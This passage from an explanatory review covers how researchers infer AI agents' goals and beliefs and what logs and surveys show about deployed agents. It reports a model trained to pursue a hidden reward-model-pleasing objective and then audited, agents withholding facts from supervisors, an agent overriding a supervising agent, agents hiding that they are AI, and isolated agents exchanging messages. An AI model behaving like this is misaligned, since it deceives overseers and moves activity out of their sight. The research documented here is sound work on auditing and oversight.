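- *completeness*: the model picks one of the options instead of producing some other text;
- *reflexivity*: it gives two identical options the same probability, whatever their labels;
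- *monotonicity*: it prefers an option with a higher return and less risk;
- *transitivity*: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C;
- *continuity*: as an option gradually improves from worse than another to better, there is a point at which the model is indifferent;
- *independence of irrelevant alternatives*: adding a clearly worse third option doesn't change the relative odds of the first two.

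The models scored almost perfectly on monotonicity, transitivity and continuity, and worst on reflexivity and independence. Moving an option to another position could change how much a model favoured it, and so could adding an option that no sensible investor would choose. A model that picks A 70% of the time when A and B are identical scores 0.6 for reflexivity, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

A model's ranking of the options was fairly stable, but the strength of its preference varied more. This variation matters most when two options are close, because a small shift can then reverse the choice. An observer could mistake the effect of the layout for a difference in goals.

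Buchanan and Foster also estimated each model's risk aversion, β (not the β of Boltzmann choice). They assumed that a model values an investment with expected return μ and standard deviation σ at μ − β(σ² + μ²). Suppose option A returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and option B returns 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. With these figures as decimals, B has the higher value if β is below 0.07/0.0419 ≈ 1.67, and A does if β is above it. All twelve models were risk-averse, but to different degrees, so the choice of model affects the portfolio a user gets.

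The study collected quick answers to short questions that included every relevant number, and it did not test models that reason before they answer. An agent that can look up an investment's history has its own beliefs about risk, so its choices would reflect those beliefs as well as its attitude to risk.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

Even when an observer can't identify an agent's reward exactly, a particular goal may explain much of its behaviour. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a way to measure how well a goal explains an agent's behaviour. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that attributing goals to a system is justified when it helps predict what the system does.

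Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, compares two predictions of an agent's behaviour. One treats every action as equally likely. The other assumes that the agent pursues a particular payoff with some degree of competence:

1. For each average payoff that the agent could achieve, find the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible.
2. Among these policies, choose the one that best predicts the agent's actions.
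3. Take the average logarithm of the probability it gave to those actions, and subtract the same figure for random guessing.

In symbols, the score of a policy π is

max over π′ of E[ Σ ( ln π′(D | what the agent observed) − ln(1/n) ) ]

The sum runs over the agent's decisions D, n is the number of actions at each, and π′ ranges over the policies from step 1. The average is over what happens when the agent follows π.

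In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse sees a piece of cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives the cheese's direction a probability of 0.8, so the average log probability of the mouse's move is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln ½ = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moved towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum.

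A mouse that always moved away from the cheese would also score 0.69, since the cheese's location predicts its behaviour equally well. The score is therefore the same whether an agent pursues a goal or avoids it, although MacDermott and colleagues note that adding a minus sign for worse-than-random performance would separate the two cases. The score is zero if the agent can't affect the payoff. If the observer doesn't know the payoff, the score is the highest one found across a chosen set of payoffs.

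MacDermott and colleagues ran a test on a 4-by-10 grid where an agent had to reach a goal while wind pushed it towards a cliff. As they made the agent's actions more random, its goal-directedness score fell towards zero. When they made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four, the score for the true goal also fell, because success on an easy task is weaker evidence that an agent is trying. But the score stayed high when they used a neural network to search for the payoff that best explained the behaviour. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than its actual one explained its behaviour better.

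An observer using the measure can also mistake a means for an end. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect one thing only through another, it scores at least as high for the intermediate thing as for the final one. For example, an invoice agent that can get money to suppliers only by making bank transfers will score at least as high for making transfers as for suppliers having money.

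An agent's goal-directedness score depends heavily on what the observer chooses to measure. An agent that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of taking exactly those actions. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards its own text would reveal little. An agent can also get a low score just because the observer didn't measure what it is pursuing. Computing the score requires trying out other policies in the agent's environment, so an operator can't compute it from logs alone.

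### Effort compared with ability

A low score on this measure doesn't show whether the agent is indifferent to the goal or bad at achieving it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing an agent's performance with what its own abilities should allow:

goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance)

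In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower using two blocks from a set of three to five, each between 5 and 10 cm high. The model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. The researchers separately asked the model to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 towers to find out how tall the towers would be if the model estimated heights as well in the full task as it did in the separate test.

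Two blocks picked at random have an average total height of 15 cm. If a model should be able to build 17 cm towers given how well it measures, but builds 16.5 cm towers, its score is (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75. A model that is poor at measuring can still score 1 if it does as well as its ability allows.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and got 10.17 cm for one and 10.29 cm for another, a difference far smaller than the likely error. It wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it did not, and it built a worse tower than it could have. The agents that judged a source useless but kept searching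 it behaved similarly.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. GPT-4o could carry out a given building plan almost perfectly, but did no better than other models when it also had to make the plan. The models ranked in roughly the same order across four main tasks, which suggests that the score measures something about the model as well as the task. However, all the tasks involved blocks, and newer models have replaced those in the study.

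Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, the model performed well below what its measuring ability should have allowed.

An observer can't tell from a low score what the model was doing instead. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to keep their output short or to finish quickly, and that either aim would conflict with careful measurement. The model may also have failed to see how the parts of the task fit together, although this seems to have been rare, judging by the logs. The same towers would fit a decision model in which the agent skips measurements because attention takes effort, or one in which it skips them because it has a hidden preference for brevity.

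### Reading beliefs from inside the model

An action that looks like a mistake may be sensible given what the agent believes. Arghal and colleagues tested this by trying to read a model's beliefs from its internal activity. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, move through grids towards a goal one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from no walls to a full maze. The model could see the whole grid as text.

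The researchers trained a *probe*, a small separate network, to predict from the model's internal activity what was in each square. The probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. It usually placed the agent and the goal near their true positions but was often wrong about walls. The researchers then compared each of the model's moves with the best moves on the true grid and on the grid the probe reconstructed.

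| Grid size | Moves that were best on the true grid | Moves that were best on the reconstructed grid | Mistakes on the true grid that were best on the reconstructed grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

On average, 58% of the model's mistaken actions would have been correct if the reconstructed grid had been the real one. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures come from an imprecise picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

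The evidence for this is suggestive, but some of these matches would happen by chance. There are only four possible moves, and two are often equally good, so some mistaken moves would look correct even on a wrong map. The true grid also predicted the model's moves better overall than the reconstructed one. When the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, the reconstructed grids matched more moves than the true grid, but allowing more positions also makes more moves count as correct.

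It is also unclear whether the model chooses its moves using the information that the probe found. The researchers tested this by replacing parts of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid in which the agent or the goal was elsewhere. The model's moves changed only when they replaced activity in every layer at once, and only at certain positions in the text. Replacing single layers at the positions where the probe worked had no effect.

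A change to the environment gave clearer evidence about the model's goals. In some grids, the model had to collect a key to open a door on the way to the goal, and it always collected the key. An observer couldn't tell from this alone whether it wanted the key for its own sake. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model collected it only 17% of the time, so it had mostly treated the key as a means of reaching the goal. But 75% of its mistakes in the grids without a door were moves towards the key, so the key still attracted it to some extent. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from descriptions of games that keys are worth having.

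### Is the goal in the agent or in the observer's model?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, because a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system, and the observer chooses that model.

Some of MacDermott and colleagues' examples concern goals that behaviour can't reveal. If there is no cheese in the grid, wandering at random is as good a way to get cheese as any other. If the cheese is a black hole that the mouse will fall into whichever way it goes, the mouse's choices also reveal nothing. Their measure is zero in both cases, as long as the observer describes the situation correctly. That seems right for a measure of evidence, since a mouse in an empty grid may still want cheese but can't show it.

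Deciding how precisely to describe a goal is harder. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, any food, or to have the cheese now and eat it later. All these goals would lead to the same run. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that a goal has endless variations and that an observer can't list them all. They add that most measures treat an agent as if it were alone. If two mice compete for the cheese, one may move away from it as a bluff. To interpret that move, the observer has to work out what each mouse expects of the other, which quickly becomes impractical to calculate.

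MacDermott and colleagues could accept much of this, because Dennett's approach already attributes goals based on how useful they are for prediction. They describe their score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides. The observer chooses the variables but doesn't decide how accurate the resulting predictions are. Suppose one auditor thinks that an invoice agent pays valid invoices, and another thinks that it pays invoices the database lists as valid. Both explanations fit the record equally well while the database is accurate. When the database contains an error, the auditors predict different payments, and at least one of them will be wrong.

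The objection is therefore a good reason not to treat a goal-directedness score as a fact about the agent alone, or to compare scores based on different variables. But some descriptions of an agent's goals are still better than others. A description that keeps predicting correctly after conditions change is more useful to an operator than one that fits only past behaviour, even if nothing inside the agent corresponds to it.

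### Checking methods against a known objective

Researchers can test a method for inferring objectives by giving a model a known objective and checking whether the method recovers it. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model to have particular levels of risk aversion, and its choices matched those levels closely. This supports their method for measuring risk aversion, at least on the same kind of question. But this was an easy test, because they knew which kind of preference to look for and the model had no reason to hide it.

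In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to do whatever it believed would score well with reward models, the systems that rate a model's responses during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the objective was. Three teams found it, using the model's behaviour, its internal activity and its training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, did not find it.

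With four teams and one model, the result can't show how often an audit would succeed. It does fit the theoretical results, since the least successful team had access only to the model's behaviour. Researchers had also deliberately given the model its objective, through training data that mentioned it. An objective that arose by accident might leave fewer traces in the data.

### Changes that tell explanations apart

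An operator who can change an agent's situation can rule out some explanations, but not every change helps. Raising the stakes might seem a good way to separate what an agent believes from how much it minds a loss. The agent approves an invoice when

(probability valid / probability invalid) × (weight on gains / weight on losses) > 1

For an agent that thinks an invoice is 60% likely to be valid and weighs gains and losses equally, the left side is 1.5. For one that thinks it is 40% likely and weighs losses half as much as gains, the left side is about 1.33. If the operator gradually raises the loss from a false payment, the second agent will start to reject the invoice slightly earlier than the first. But an agent that gives the invoice a 3/7 chance (about 43%) of being valid and weighs losses half as much as gains also has a left side of 1.5, so it will switch at the same point as the first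 agent.

An observer can't tell these two agents apart by giving them new evidence either. If a check is right 80% of the time, a report of "valid" multiplies the left side by 4 for both agents, and a report of "invalid" divides it by 4. The agents therefore make the same decision for every combination of stakes and reports.

The operator can tell the two agents apart by fixing the probability that an invoice is valid. Suppose the agent has to decide on an invoice drawn at random from a batch in which it knows that 45% are valid. An agent that weighs gains and losses equally values approval at 0.45 × 10 − 0.55 × 10 = −1, so it rejects the invoice. An agent that weighs losses half as much values approval at 0.45 × 10 − 0.55 × 5 = 1.75, so it approves.

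| Change | Explanations it can tell apart | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Raise all the stakes | Attention that responds to incentives, and a signal of fixed quality | Beliefs and the weight on losses |
| Reverse the report of a check | An agent that uses the check, and one that ignores it | Why an agent ignores it |
| Use a batch with a known share of valid invoices | Beliefs and the weight on losses | Whether the agent accepts the stated share |
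| Make a usual step unnecessary, as with the key | A means and an end | Goals that predict the same behaviour in both settings |
| Reorder the options | A preference, and an effect of the layout | What the preference is for |

Amin and Singh showed in 2016 that an operator can in principle identify an agent's goal from its behaviour if the operator can design as many environments as necessary. According to Arghal and colleagues, this requires that the agent sees the whole state, always chooses the best action and behaves just as well in new environments. The first two conditions remove uncertainty about what the agent believes and how it chooses, respectively. Arghal and colleagues think language-model agents are unlikely to meet these conditions.

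## Observations and surveys of agents in use

An operator can narrow down the explanations for an agent's choices by changing the agent's situation, but people who use agents for real work seldom run such tests. Most of what outsiders know about agents in use comes from company logs, surveys of developers and product documentation. Each source covers only part of a decision model.

### How long an agent runs before a person steps in

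Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two samples of the company's own data. The first covers sessions with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which the company can follow from start to finish. The second covers 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents that run on Anthropic's models. For each call, the company has the text the model was working from, but it can't reliably link separate calls into one task.

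In Claude Code, a turn begins when the agent starts work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter as many new users arrived. Turn length is hard to interpret because a faster model finishes the same work sooner, while a more ambitious user assigns longer tasks.

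People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Unlike the human in the off-switch game, a user who turns on automatic approval has to notice a problem and step in without being asked.

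Anthropic takes the higher interruption rate as a sign of active monitoring. That is plausible, but the rate depends both on how often something goes wrong and on how often the user notices. Suppose something goes wrong in 10% of turns and new users catch half of these problems, so they interrupt 5% of turns. Experienced users would interrupt 9% of turns if they caught 90% of the problems. Their rate would also be 9% if they still caught only half but gave the agent harder work that went wrong in 18% of turns. People who dislike the product are also less likely to reach 750 sessions, so the experienced group may have been more trusting from the start.

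The sample of tool calls has a different bias, because an agent that makes many calls is counted many times. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the calls. If a coding job took 50 calls and a customer-service job took 5, coding would make up 91% of the calls even if there were equal numbers of both jobs.

A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the calls, and 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. Claude made both classifications, and in checks it sometimes found human involvement where there was none. Customers may also review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it, so the true share of reviewed actions could be higher or lower than 73%. The sample may also include security tests and simulated transactions.

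### Why an agent stops to ask

Claude Code asks for clarification more often than people interrupt it. It asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Claude also used 500,000 completed turns to classify the reasons for stopping. The most common reasons correspond to different gaps in a decision model.

| Reason for stopping | Share | What the agent lacks |
|---|---|---|
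| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | The user's preference |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | A fact about the state |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Part of the payoff |
| To request credentials or access | 12% | An available action |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | Permission, or the user's judgement |

People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). So at least some of the time, the agent carried on without information that the user had and considered important.

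Claude asks more questions on complex tasks, as an agent would if it weighed the value of an answer against the user's time. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some awareness of its own uncertainty, but cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. The pattern could also be a trained habit, since Anthropic trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous. The product's Plan Mode setting may also affect how often Claude stops.

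Suppose an invoice agent can ask a manager who always knows whether an invoice is valid, and each question takes time worth 2. If the invoice is 50% likely to be valid, her answer is worth 5, so the agent should ask. If it is 90% likely to be valid, approving without asking is worth 8 on average. Her answer would raise this only to 9, a gain of less than 2, so the agent shouldn't ask. A second agent has learned to ask about any invoice longer than two pages. If the long invoices are also the doubtful ones, both agents ask about the same invoices, so their logs look identical.

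An experimenter could tell the two agents apart by giving them long invoices with clear proof of validity, because only the second would still ask. Usage logs rarely contain such a test, since nobody varies invoice length and the agent's uncertainty separately. A habit of asking may still be a good policy if the developer weighed the value of questions in advance, as a designer of bounded-optimal programs would.

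### How people and agents divide the decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, and about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

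In decision-model terms, people defined much of the payoff and the agent chose most of the actions. These figures don't show who made the most important decisions, because choosing a database counts the same as choosing a file name.

A typical session had about four exchanges, and each prompt led to about ten actions. Claude took about eight actions per prompt when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when it made over 80% of the planning decisions itself.

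The agent also took more actions per prompt for users who seemed to know the subject, about 12 for experts compared with five for novices. Sessions by novices ended in *verified success* 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Verified success requires both a model's judgment that the user achieved the goal and firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved code or the user's explicit confirmation.

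Anthropic compared sessions that matched on kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and the user's broad occupational group. This rules out some other explanations for the link between expertise and success, but both ratings come from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user. A user whose plan keeps failing may receive many corrections, which could lower both ratings. The study therefore can't show how much better a novice would do after learning the subject.

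The labels passed some checks. For example, automatically recorded data included code changes for more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or changing code. But the study doesn't measure whether anyone used the code afterwards. It also leaves out sessions in which agents run without a person present, which account for a substantial share of activity and are where an agent's own decisions matter most.

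### Evidence from outside the company

Outsiders can't repeat either analysis on Anthropic's private logs, and the company has a commercial interest in how people see its product. *SWE-chat* (2026) offers a partial check. It collects sessions from developers who install an open-source recording tool and links each session to the resulting code, marking whether a person or an agent wrote each line. By September 2026, it contained more than 229,000 prompts and 2 million tool calls from over 700 public code repositories.

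Other researchers can read these sessions and dispute the classifications. However, the sample has its own bias because it includes only open-source developers who agreed to be recorded. It would leave out programmers who work on confidential code, such as those at a bank.

*How are AI agents used?* (2026) examines what agents could do across providers. It tracks 177,000 public tools that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software, and classifies them by the actions they allow. It estimates use from downloads, which show that somebody obtained a tool, but not whether an agent called it or what the agent had seen before calling it.

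### What the builders of deployed agents report

Many companies don't publish logs, so researchers have to interview or survey them. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Their main results cover the 20 teams and the 86 survey responses about agents in production or pilot use. Respondents could skip questions, so many percentages are based on fewer answers.

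These agents had limited freedom. Among 60 systems, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 case studies, developers had set out the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent that prepares requests for insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. Another investigates software failures but can only read the production systems, so it writes a report for an engineer instead of fixing them.

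A fixed workflow makes much of the information structure explicit because it determines what the agent looks up and when. The step limit is also a known bound, but people chose it for reliability, so it doesn't measure how much information the language model can use or the cost of attention in the sense of rational inattention.

The payoff is much harder to observe. Of the 31 respondents who described how they evaluated their agents, 74% relied on people to check the output. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no set of test cases with known answers. Even the operator may not know the payoff when the agent acts. For example, a mistake by an agent that handles insurance may be discovered only when a payment is lost or a patient's approval is delayed. Teams could measure time saved more easily, which may help explain why 80% of respondents gave productivity as a reason for using agents and only 12%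 mentioned reducing risk.

### Failures in the records of agent teams

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined 1,642 records that include both the agents' messages and their actions. The records come from seven software frameworks running benchmark tasks, mainly in coding and mathematics, rather than from customers' work, but the researchers read them much as an operator would read logs after a failure.

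Six experts first read 150 records and grouped the problems they found into 14 kinds of failure. Three of them then labelled records independently and refined the definitions until they largely agreed. OpenAI's o1 language model labelled the full collection. In a comparison with the experts' labels, it found 77% of the failures they had marked, and 83% of the failures it marked were correct.

| Kind of failure | Share |
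|---|---|
| Repeating steps | 15.7% |
| Acting in a way that doesn't match the stated reasoning | 13.2% |
| Not recognising that the task is finished | 12.4% |
| Not following the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| Assuming something instead of asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| Losing earlier context | 2.8% |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| Withholding important information | 0.85% |

The shares of all 14 kinds of failure add up to about 100%, so they appear to be shares of the recorded failures, not of the tasks.

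Agents seem to withhold information rarely in these records, although they often failed to share facts in controlled team experiments. The difference may come from the tasks, since coding and mathematics benchmarks usually don't give each agent private facts that the others need. Withholding may also seem rare because a missing message is harder to notice than a wrong one. In one record, an agent with access to a phone application knew the required username format but didn't tell its supervisor, which didn't ask, and the logins kept failing. Cemri and colleagues note that a missing fact may look much the same in a record whether one agent withheld it, another ignored it or the software lost it.

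The researchers also changed some of the systems while keeping the same language model. In ChatDev, a framework that assigns company roles to agents, one agent sometimes ended a discussion without the agreement of the "chief executive" agent. Giving the chief executive the final say helped raise the success rate by 9.4%, and adding a check against the overall goal raised it by 15.6%. These tests are better evidence about causes than the failure counts because they compare the changed system with an unchanged one. The models, mostly from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generations, are now old, so the shares of failures may differ in current systems.

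### What developers disclose

A customer choosing an agent may have only the developer's documentation to rely on. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) searched for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 widely used agents. They used public material and correspondence with developers, and did not test the agents. Only four developers gave substantive comments on their entries.

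Developers disclose more about what their agents can do than about how safe they are. The researchers could usually find out whether an agent edits files, clicks on web pages or updates customer records. But they found no information for 135 of the 240 safety entries, and 25 of the 30 agents had no published results from internal safety tests. Some developers may have run tests without publishing the results.

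Ten agents show users their reasoning and a detailed record of their actions, and six show only a summary of the reasoning. Documentation for 20 agents describes a way to pause or stop them. People on the other side of a transaction usually learn less. For 21 agents, the researchers found no documentation that the agent discloses by default that it is an AI, and six agents present themselves to websites as ordinary browsers. A supplier might therefore not know that it is dealing with an AI agent and needs a decision model of one.

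Sometimes no single company has full information about an agent. HubSpot, for example, sells software that businesses use to build their own agents. HubSpot can't foresee every use, and its customers can't inspect the underlying language model.

Developers can also be wrong about what their agents observe. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, agents at OpenAI that were supposed to be isolated from one another were exchanging messages.

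The table shows how much of a decision model an outsider could fill in from each of the main sources.

| Source | Observations | Actions | Payoff | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Only through a model's classifications | Kinds of tool call, questions and pauses | Mostly blank | Running time, but not what limits it |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Only through a model's classifications | Number of actions and who made the decisions | Signs of success in the session | Blank |
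| *SWE-chat* | Recorded sessions | Tool calls and changes to code | Partial, from the code that developers keep | Blank |
| *How are AI agents used?* | Blank | Tools that agents could use | Blank | Blank |
| Pan and colleagues | What the workflow supplies, as teams describe it | Permitted steps | Stated goals, often with no score | Limits on steps |
| Cemri and colleagues | Messages and tool results | Complete records | Benchmark results | Some cases of lost context |
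| Staufer and colleagues | Mostly blank | Documented tools and permissions | Mostly blank | Some approval and stopping rules |

None of these sources directly reveals an agent's objective, and even a complete record can fit several.

### Missing comparison groups

A habit can be common among successful deployments without having contributed to their success. Suppose 100 companies limit their agents to ten steps and 50 set no limit, and 60% of the projects in each group fail. Forty projects with a limit and 20 without one survive, so a survey of the survivors would find that two thirds have a limit, although the limit made no difference. Pan and colleagues have good evidence that teams choose short workflows for reliability, because the teams said so in interviews. To measure how much the limits help, researchers would also need data on failed projects.

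Their survey's comparison of agents with other ways of doing the work has a similar problem. Among respondents who had evaluated an alternative, 83% preferred the agent, but these respondents had already put an agent into use. Only 39% of deployed systems had been compared with existing software or human work. The researchers also recruited partly through their own professional networks. They present the results as evidence of how practitioners work, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

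Anthropic concludes that current models could handle more autonomy than people give them. Part of its evidence is an estimate by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 can complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while the longest turns in Claude Code last only about 42 minutes. But the five hours are the time a person would need, not the time the agent runs, so an agent that finishes a five-hour task in 40 minutes may already be using all of its ability. Anthropic acknowledges that the two figures aren't directly comparable, but still cites them together as evidence.

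Its other reason comes from its own staff's use of Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Better models, better software or more practice could explain both changes, so the figures don't show that intervening less often did no harm.

Anthropic argues to policymakers that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. But while its data show that many experienced users stop approving each action, they don't show how many harmful actions those users miss as a result. Researchers could measure this by randomly assigning users either to approve each step or to monitor the agent and interrupt it. They would plant the same errors in both groups' tasks and count how many each group catches before the errors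 do damage.
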